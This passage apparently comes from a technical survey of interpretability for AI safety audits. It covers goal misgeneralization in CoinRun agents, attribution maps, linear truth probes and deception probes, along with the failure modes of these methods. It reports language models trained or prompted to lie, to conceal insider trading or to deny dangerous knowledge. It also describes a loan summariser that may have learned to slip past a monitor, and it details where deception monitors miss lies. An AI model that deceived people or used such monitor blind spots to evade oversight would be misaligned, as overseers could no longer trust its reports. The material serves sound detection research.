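A map of the second network would highlight the coin strongly, and the map would be accurate. But the network got those numbers by accident during training, since the reward did not favour them over the others. Hilton and colleagues' best guess was that this kind of arithmetic explained why some of their maps had unexpected signs.

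Langosco and colleagues give another example, in which the two candidate goals share the same pixels. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, not counting cases in which the red line blocked its way. A map made during training could at best have highlighted the line. It could not have shown whether the colour or the shape mattered, because a map only marks locations and both properties were in the same place.

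### What the maps showed after the move

When the group applied Hilton and colleagues' tools to levels with a moved coin, the coin generally no longer raised the value estimate. They repeated the search for features on these levels and found none that responded to coins regardless of the surroundings. Coins appeared among the examples for several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The group called these results somewhat inconclusive.

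A commenter on the group's write-up agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end, but questioned what the maps contributed. The group had used the altered levels both to choose the features and to measure their effects, so the original coin direction might still have had some influence, but too little for the method to select it. The commenter thought it would have been better to take the directions from ordinary levels and then measure their effects on altered ones. If the coin did matter less, the feature could have responded less to coins, or the value estimate could have depended less on the feature. The analysis did not distinguish between these explanations.

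The comment also warned against reading too much into features whose top examples contained coins. A feature that gives coins only a little weight may still have them in most of its strongest examples, which is the same problem as in the first premise. Similarly, in Hilton and colleagues' own analysis, all the examples for one feature contained buzzsaws, although the feature often responded to platforms without them.

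Another problem raised in the comment is that the published model had been trained on a slightly different version of the game, in which two small squares on the screen show the character's speed. The altered levels lacked these squares, which could have affected that model's maps. This cannot explain the main result, because Langosco and colleagues used one version of the game to train and run their own agents, which still ignored the coin.

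Direct comparisons gave clearer results than the gradient maps. Langosco and colleagues measured their agent's value estimate on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no significant difference at any stage, but the estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. Their gradient maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but they found the signs of the gradients hard to interpret and used only the magnitudes. They concluded that the maps could not rule out the coin having some importance.

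The critic's value estimate did not describe the agent's goal either. It peaked just before the end wall, which suggested that the goal was to reach the wall. When the researchers tested this by making the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and each time went straight through and kept going right, away from where the value estimate was highest. The actor was following something like "move right", and neither the actor nor the critic depended on the coin, so an auditor with a perfect map of the value estimate would still have inferred the wrong goal.

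### Representing, valuing and pursuing

The coin case involves three separate claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What researchers found in CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| The network represents the coin | A feature responds to coins and not to other things | A feature did so in ordinary levels, but less clearly once the coin moved |
| The coin raises the value estimate in training situations | An attribution map, or a comparison with and without the coin | It did in Hilton and colleagues' agent, according to the maps |
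| The agent pursues the coin elsewhere | The agent goes to the coin when it is not at the end | Agents generally ran past it |

The first two claims can be true without the third. An agent may represent something because it predicts reward, because it is dangerous, or because it once helped in training. An agent may also value something only temporarily. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents needed keys to open chests but got a reward only for the chests. An agent trained on levels where keys were scarce collected more keys than it could use when they became plentiful. During training, a map that highlighted keys would have fit both an agent that pursued chests and one that simply collected keys.

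A safety audit can easily confuse these claims. If an auditor finds that a language model has a feature for honesty that raises its estimate of how well a conversation is going, the auditor has learned that the model represents honesty and associates it with success. But honest answers may have coincided with approval throughout training, as the coin coincided with the end of the level, so the auditor would still not know what the model does when an honest answer would not win approval.

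### In defence of the maps

In CoinRun, attribution maps did help explain how the agent behaves in ordinary levels, where the maps were made. The researchers used attribution to pick out the buzzsaw feature among many others, and confirmed their most important claim by removing that feature, which had the effect they predicted. They also used attribution to explain individual failures, such as one in which a passing enemy hid a buzzsaw from view until it was too late.

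Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already proposed using maps this way, as a source of hypotheses. They reviewed how researchers used maps to explain game-playing agents and found that many of the explanations were subjective and impossible to falsify. They then turned some of these explanations into predictions about how an agent would respond to a change in the game, and tested the predictions on Atari games. A map that highlights both the coin and the wall is therefore useful, because researchers can move one of them and see whether the agent behaves differently.

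Still, changing the environment exposed the wrong goal, whereas the maps made beforehand had pointed towards the coin. The change also suggested a remedy. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

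This approach depends on someone thinking of the right change. The coin is easy to move, and CoinRun contains few other objects. With a language model, it is much less clear which features of training happened to coincide with good behaviour. Some situations that would distinguish between the possible goals may also be too dangerous to create.

Editing the network might have given a warning without moving anything in the game. Hilton and colleagues reported removing the features for buzzsaws and left-moving enemies, but not the one for coins. If the agent had still completed levels as before without its coin feature, that would have been a reason to doubt that it was looking for coins, though not proof, because it could have had a second way of detecting them, as it did with buzzsaws.

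## Linear probes as a test for a named concept

To use a linear probe, an auditor names the concept in advance and labels examples with and without it, so it doesn't matter that deception has no characteristic appearance. But the labels have to capture the relation between what a model states and what it represents as true, so the results depend heavily on the labeller's judgement.

### From a coloured plot to a measurement

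In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) began by plotting the activations of Meta's LLaMA-2 language models on short statements that were plainly true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They used principal component analysis to reduce the activations to two dimensions. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the true statements clustered on one side of the plot and the false ones on the other.

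Principal component analysis does not use truth labels. Marks and Tegmark added those afterwards by colouring the dots, and without the colours a viewer would see at most two clouds of dots and could not tell what separated them. The researchers had also built each dataset so that little besides truth varied. In a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, statements about numbers clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained "eighty". When the researchers took activations from the last word of a statement instead of the full stop after it, the clusters sometimes reflected that word, with one cluster for statements ending in "China".

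The plots were also inconsistent with each other. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y". In one of that model's layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was at right angles to the direction for their negations. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the plots mix truth with other features, such as how closely two words are associated. Paris and France are closely associated, which goes with truth in "Paris is in France" but with falsehood in "Paris is not in France". Fitting a classifier to the affirmative sentences and testing it on the negated ones can help determine which feature separates them, which is not possible from a plot of the affirmative sentences alone.

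### Fitting and scoring a probe

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect contrasting examples and label them, for instance as honest or deceptive.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer and token.
3. Fit a direction that separates the two groups.
4. Choose a threshold, using examples that played no part in the fitting.
5. Measure the errors on further examples that played no part in any earlier step.

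The examples should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 conversations labelled by whether the last reply contains a statement the model knows to be false. In many of them, a user asks the model whether its previous answer was accurate. The dataset includes both "Yes" and "No" replies after honest answers and after dishonest ones, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting the word "Yes" or a wrong earlier answer. They also balanced the labels and controlled for conversation length.

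Marks and Tegmark used an experiment to choose which layer and token to probe. They ran a model on a true statement, copied one activation at a time into a run on a false statement, and recorded which copies pushed the model towards answering "true". Activations at the full stop in the middle layers had a large effect, apparently because the model summarises the whole statement there.

To fit the direction, most researchers use logistic regression. For an activation h, the probe computes

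P(deceptive | h) = σ(wᵀh + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector w is the direction, b shifts the threshold, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to maximise the probability of the correct labels.

The difference-of-means method needs no training. It takes the average activation for each group and subtracts one from the other:

θ = μ(deceptive) − μ(honest), and the score of h is θᵀh

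Suppose the honest examples average (1, 0) and the deceptive ones average (3, 1). The direction is the difference between them, (2, 1). The honest average scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 and the deceptive average scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, so a natural threshold is halfway between them, at 4.5. A new activation of (2.5, 1.5) scores 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, so the probe classifies it as deceptive. In the logistic form, with w = (2, 1) and b = −4.5, the probe gives the same activation a probability of σ(2), or about 0.88, of being deceptive.

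That figure deserves some caution because a linear probe measures only how far an activation extends along one direction. The activation (0, 7) also scores 7, the same as the average deceptive example, although it lies far from every average.

The two methods can also disagree. Suppose that truth adds (2, 0) to an activation, while the length of the statement, which has nothing to do with truth, adds (−2, −2), (0, 0) or (2, 2):

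| | Short | Medium | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | (−2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| True statements | (0, −2) | (2, 0) | (4, 2) | (2, 0) |

The difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly the direction of truth. But it misclassifies the long false statement and the short true one, because length also moves activations along that direction. Logistic regression would favour the direction (1, −1), which separates the groups perfectly, with every true statement scoring 2 and every false one 0, but differs from the direction of truth. Marks and Tegmark describe this weakness of logistic regression and offer a correction to the difference of means for classifying data like the training set. In the larger models, they found the two methods about equally accurate on new datasets, although adding the difference-of-means direction to activations usually changed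 the model's answers more.

A reply has many tokens, so someone also has to decide how to combine their scores. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define the standard linear probe for a whole text as the average over its tokens:

f = (1/n) Σ wᵀxⱼ, where xⱼ is the activation at token j

Averaging the token scores can hide a short lie in a long reply. If 10 tokens score 7 and 90 score 2, the average is 2.5, well below the threshold of 4.5. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tried probes that take the highest score, or the highest average within a short window.

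### What the truth probes established

Marks and Tegmark fitted each probe on 80 per cent of a dataset and tested it on the remaining 20 per cent, then on other datasets. In the two larger models, probes fitted only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, which they could not have been if they had learned only about numbers.

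The probes might instead have detected whether a text was probable, since true statements are often more likely to appear in writing. To check this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that was neither true nor false but ended in a likely or an unlikely word. These probes worked on datasets where true statements were more probable than false ones, but did worse than chance where true statements were less probable. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. So probability alone cannot explain the success of the truth probes.

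*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason why models represent truth in such a simple way. The researchers trained a very small language model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. Telling the two apart therefore helped the model predict what came next. The model memorised individual facts quickly and learned to separate true from false only later.

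Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements are too simple to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". They also exclude deception from their definition of truth. An auditor could use a probe for false statements to detect that a technician's claim, "The backup finished last night", is false, but not to find out whether she lied or misread the log. If the model being probed wrote the sentence, a high score for falsehood would be evidence that the model represents it as false, which is one condition for lying, but would not show whether the model intended to deceive.

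### Whether the probe has learned the labels by itself

A probe with enough parameters can also reach high accuracy by memorising which label goes with which example. Its accuracy then shows little about how the model represents the concept.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. These tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

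| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good if judged only on real tags. The control task shows that the largest could have reached almost the same accuracy on arbitrary labels, so its 97.3 per cent is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Comparison with the control task can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

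*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the reasoning behind control tasks. Its method, which probes a model through prompts, scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. That would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that a probe's score on random labels does not necessarily come from the probe alone. The activations already identify the word, which is most of what the control task requires. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect that a probe has memorised its labels, but it does not prove it.

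Researchers still use the idea, with controls aimed at a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch it in elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control trains a probe on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, on average by 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor could similarly test a deception probe by shuffling the labels within each scenario. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels does nearly as well, the original may be detecting scenarios in which deception is common.

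### Searching for truth without labels

Labels create a further difficulty. An auditor may want to know what a model believes about a question that no human can answer, and then nobody can label the examples. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using a logical property of truth, which is that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe does not simply detect the last word. It then looks for a linear probe that minimises

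[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second, a probe could answer 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for logistic regression with labels. In one model, misleading examples in the prompt cut the accuracy of the answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent but did not reduce the accuracy of the method. This is encouraging for efforts to find out what a model represents as true when its output is false.

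However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the formula equally well. For example, if a probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of words, and the reverse for the others, both terms are always 0. The theorem doesn't show that the search will find such a probe in practice, so they tested this on film reviews, which the method was supposed to classify as positive or negative.

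In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many runs it instead identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probe detected her opinion instead of the review's. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to an assumption in the original method. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, and the method assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

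The Alice example matters for safety because language models constantly represent what other people think. A search without labels might find the beliefs of the user, or of a character the model is playing, and checking for logical consistency would not distinguish these from the model's own. Labelled examples can distinguish them if they include cases where the model's beliefs differ from those of the user or character.

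### Probes for deception

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied labelled probes to deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They used prompts to create contrasting pairs of examples and trained linear probes on the activations. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the 2025 paper reported that the probes caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses (their recall) while flagging 1 per cent of honest ones (their false positive rate).

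Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the study and found an error in the published code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered recall to 73.2 per cent, which means the probe would miss about 27 deceptive responses in 100 instead of 4. The correction changed the threshold, so the direction may be as informative as before, but anyone who uses the probe as an alarm depends on the threshold too.

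Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried a variant described in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026). After each response, they added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer "No", and applied the probe to the activations there. The denial always has the same wording, but it is false only after a deceptive response. In the original study, the variant separated deceptive responses from ordinary ones almost perfectly, though Moustafa and colleagues found that the success of such probes depends heavily on the type of lie.

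Many studies report AUROC instead of choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive reply higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance. If three honest replies score 2, 3 and 5, and two deceptive ones score 4 and 7, the deceptive reply scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. But any threshold high enough to avoid flagging an honest reply would miss the deceptive reply that scored 4.

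A high AUROC is evidence that activations carry information about a concept, but it doesn't show that a usable alarm exists. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a monitor for high-stakes requests, based on activations and visible text, with an AUROC of 0.957. At a threshold meant to flag no more than 5 per cent of harmless requests, it caught 64.2 per cent of the high-stakes ones. In a test with an agent that followed malicious instructions hidden in its data, another monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases at its 5 per cent threshold.

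### Model size and the number of directions

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) examined how probe accuracy varies with model size. The researchers told six models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to argue for either the right or a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They fitted logistic probes to the activation at the last token of each argument to detect the arguments for wrong answers. Accuracy was about chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 70 to 80 per cent for standard models with 7 billion or more. It exceeded 90 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason step by step. Within a model, the probes were near chance in early layers and most accurate about two thirds of the way through.

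Larger models may represent deception more clearly, but they were also better at following the instruction to deceive. An evaluator model classified 66.5 per cent of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2 per cent for the largest. The researchers filtered out unsuitable arguments, which should have reduced this problem, though perhaps not entirely. They also concede that a model arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be deceiving anyone, like the technician whose colleague asked her to say something untrue.

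To count the directions that carry information about deception, Boxo and colleagues fitted a probe, removed its direction from every activation, and fitted another probe to what remained. They repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. In the worked example with averages (1, 0) and (3, 1), removing the direction (2, 1) moves both averages to the same point, leaving no difference for a second difference-of-means probe to use. In the real models, it took about 20 rounds for a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 for two of the larger ones.

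Those models do not necessarily have 100 representations of deception, because a single feature can take more than one round to remove. In the example with short and long statements, truth had only one direction. If logistic regression finds (1, −1) and the researcher removes it, the true statements still score higher on average along (1, 1), and a second probe would get four of the six right. Some of the other directions could also reflect things that accompany a bad argument, such as its tone. The result does show that removing one direction is not enough to erase the information about deception from a model.

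Later studies cover much larger models. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Detection of prompted lies generally improved with the model's capability, but detection dropped sharply for models trained to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues got their best results from a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens at once, not from a linear probe. Their tests on unfamiliar tasks offer some protection against memorised labels, but Hewitt and Liang's warning about flexible probes applies more to this transformer than to a single direction.

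### Rare deception among many honest replies

Even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000,000 replies are deceptive, and that a probe has a recall of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest replies | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

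The probe flags 10,094 replies, and fewer than 1 in 100 of them are deceptive. In a test set with equal numbers of honest and deceptive replies, 99 per cent of its flags would be correct. The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

where r is the recall, f is the false positive rate and π is the share of replies that are deceptive. For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095 per cent, or 1 honest reply in 10,500.

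Confirming a rate that low takes many honest examples. If a threshold flags a share f of all honest replies, the chance that m independent honest replies all fall below it is (1 − f)ᵐ. Gao calculates from this that an operator needs at least 59 honest examples to be 95 per cent confident that a threshold flags no more than 5 per cent. For 0.01 per cent, the same calculation gives about 30,000 examples, which have to resemble the replies the probe will be used on.

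Agents make the problem worse because a monitor may check them many times during one task. Gao points out that ten independent checks, each with a false positive rate of 5 per cent, have a 40.1 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Probes need little extra compute because they use activations the model has already computed, so an operator can run one on every input and send only some cases to a language model, which needs more. Kramár and colleagues did this for requests that might help with cyberattacks. They accepted the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and used a language model for scores in between. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone and used the language model for about 8 per cent of requests, although the error estimates had wide uncertainty ranges. Their findings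 informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

In the example above, a second check on the 10,094 flagged replies, with the same error rates as the probe, would leave about 90 deceptive replies and 100 honest ones. A person could read those in a day. This assumes the two checks make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic, because the second check may well flag the same honest replies that the probe wrongly flagged.

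## Whether a deception probe has learned deception

A probe that separates deceptive examples from honest ones has found some difference between the two groups, but the groups usually differ in several ways. In the most common kind of training set, researchers tell a model to be honest in half of the examples and dishonest in the other half. A probe can succeed on such data by detecting which instruction the model received. Nobody would notice this until the probe was used on a model that deceives without being told to.

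### Four things a probe may track

A probe trained to detect deception could be responding to any of the following:

- Falsehood: the text contains a statement that the model represents as false.
- Topic: the text is about deception, as in a news report on fraud.
- Instruction: the prompt tells the model to say something false or to play a character who does.
- Intent: the model is trying to mislead someone.

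A safety audit is mainly concerned with intent, which often occurs alongside the others but doesn't have to:

| What the model does | Falsehood | Topic | Instruction | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises a fraud trial accurately | No | Yes | No | No |
| Writes a con man's lines for a user's story | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Names the wrong capital city because the user asked for a wrong answer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
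| Deletes a backup by mistake and claims that it is intact | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Hides the same mistake with a true but misleading statement | No | No | No | Yes |

If all the deceptive training examples resemble the con man's lines, a probe can fit them by detecting falsehood, topic or instruction. A probe that relied on topic or instruction would miss both replies about the backup, and one that relied on falsehood would miss the last.

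Showing that a model has the concept of deception would not be enough either, because an honest model needs that concept to warn someone about a scam. An auditor who finds the deception feature active during a conversation still can't conclude that the model is deceiving the user, because that user might have pasted in a phishing email and asked whether it is genuine.

*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe can score well without access to the intent behind a text. The study ran records of a Gemini agent at work through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to the second model's activations. The probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979. GLM had not written the text, so the probe must have relied on what GLM recognised in it. Such a probe could help an operator find suspicious transcripts, but at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9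 per cent of the transcripts with falsified claims.

### The labelling problem

To train or test a probe for intent, researchers need examples in which a model really intends to mislead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

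They take a practical view of beliefs and goals. A system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. With animals, we can often work out a belief from an action because the goal is obvious. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. With a language model, both the belief and the goal are uncertain, and in a conversation its only actions are further statements.

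Behaviour that misleads people may be only a learned reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It might have been planning to get round the monitor, or it might only have learned to write more harshly about some people. To find out, researchers would have to change the situation, for example what the monitor can see, and check whether the model adapts.

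Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is trying to deceive anyone. MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models stay honest under pressure, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher, though the question may have made it more suspicious. If the model treats the scene as fiction, it may not be trying to deceive anyone.

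A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini give up that identity. After a MASK scenario, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always worked. A researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie because Gemini gives its real name elsewhere might be mislabelling a sincere mistake.

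Researchers can avoid the question of intent by labelling known falsehoods instead. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives a typical rule, which counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. This rule assumes that the model's belief stays the same across prompts. Every lie under the rule follows an instruction to deceive, so a probe could detect the instruction rather than the lie unless the honest examples include the instruction too.

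Another approach is to label replies using the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is clear. The researcher will label any other reply as honest, even if the model planned to deceive without writing it down. A detector could then score perfectly against these labels by recognising only written plans.

Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models of their own to lie, and required each model's hidden belief to appear in its written reasoning and affect how it did other tasks. For example, one model claimed not to know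 a user's gender when asked, but used feminine word forms when it translated the user's sentence into French.

They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed. Random guessing would score 0.5. Two activation probes and a classifier based on the model's answer probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts told the original models to lie. On the models trained to lie, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose lies were visible there. Cooney and colleagues point out that confirming that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so a test of this kind can include only lies that some other method can find.

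Many concepts are much easier to label than deception. The probes that Kramár and colleagues developed for Gemini are meant to detect requests that could help with cyberattacks, and a person can usually label a request by reading it, without knowing what the model believes. Such probes can still generalise unevenly, but engineers can collect the requests they misclassify, label these and train the probes again. With deception, engineers may not be able to tell which replies the probe misclassified.

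### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

Probes for truth failed on unfamiliar examples before anyone applied them to strategic deception. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had trained on true and false statements. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the probes misclassified negated versions of statements from their training data. Negating a true statement makes it false, so a probe that tracked truth should have classified the two versions differently.

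Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests for failures like this on a larger scale. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets, written by four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the lies are responses to an instruction to lie. In other datasets, a model conceals insider trading or denies having dangerous knowledge, and two datasets use models trained to lie. The benchmark treats what a model consistently says when it isn't under pressure to lie as its belief.

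Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, report that probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions had balanced accuracy close to chance on most of the datasets. In the hardest dataset, the model is asked only whether it knows the answers to questions about hazardous subjects. On this dataset, the benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, so in 88 per cent of pairs it scored the honest reply as more deceptive than the lie. Reversing the probe would have given an AUROC of 0.88, but an auditor without labelled lies of this kind would not know to reverse it.

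Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe on the model's middle layer, and the AUROC rose to 0.936. At the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1 per cent of ordinary replies, the probe still caught none of the 139 lies. A language model that read the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it could not detect these lies either, because the transcript does not show whether the tested model knows the answer.

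### The same lies in another style

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, changed the style of the replies instead of the kind of lie. The experiment used four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and 1,000 factual questions, each asked once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to give a false answer. Kumar trained probes on these replies and then told the models to answer in eight other styles, such as that of a pirate, a child or a robot:

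| Model size (parameters) | AUROC, original style | Average AUROC, eight other styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 1.000 | 0.485 |

Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar concludes that narrow training data entirely caused the earlier collapse.

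The improvement is real, but that conclusion is too strong, because the second experiment also used a different layer for the largest model. At the new layer, a probe trained only on the original style scored 0.921 on the four unseen styles, compared with an average of 0.485 at the old layer. The varied training data therefore directly accounts for only the rise from 0.921 to 0.983, though it may also have helped Kumar find the better layer.

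Kumar also found that in 29 to 41 per cent of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model answered correctly despite the instruction. In the largest model, the probe's AUROC was 1.000 when the deceptive examples were successful lies and 0.998 when they were correct answers. A probe for falsehood should have scored the correct answers as honest, so this one was probably detecting the instruction. Kumar notes that a model might also intend to lie and fail, which would produce the same result.

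Researchers can rule out the instruction as an explanation by comparing true and false replies to the same prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 8,916 replies from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight published probes it tested failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. It is unclear what a probe should do here, since the character's claims are false but may be true from the character's point of view. A user who wants to know whether a probe detects falsehood still needs to know whether it tracks the facts or the character's point of view.

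### The wording of the training instruction

Natarajan and colleagues studied a training method in which the honest and deceptive examples are designed to differ only in the instruction. The model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and then receives the same sentence in both cases, such as one about the blue whale. The researchers discard the last five tokens so that the probe does not see how the sentence ends. They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the factual sentences, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and none of the other factors explained more than 3 per cent.

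They then tested probes on ten deception datasets. The standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate examples, raised this to 0.721. Picking the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797. The largest gain was on one part of MASK, where instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

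The figure of 0.797 is optimistic because it depends on choosing instructions using the test results, which an auditor could not do. To see whether the choice could be made in advance, the researchers generated test sets for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and forgery. The probe meant for a given type beat the standard probe in 12 of the 16 cases but ranked among the top three for that type in only eight. Matching a probe to an expected kind of deception probably helps, though not reliably.

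Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a lie. The probes' training data cannot support that conclusion, because the intent to deceive always occurs together with an instruction to deceive. In one test, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson was told to protect the company's reputation but gave a truthful answer about software problems. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie. A probe trained with instructions about outright lies correctly classified it as honest.

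### Searching for directions that transfer

If a probe fails because it relies on quirks of its training data, restricting the directions it can use might help. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and took the first three principal components of these averages. They then trained a probe on another dataset, giving it only each reply's position along those three directions.

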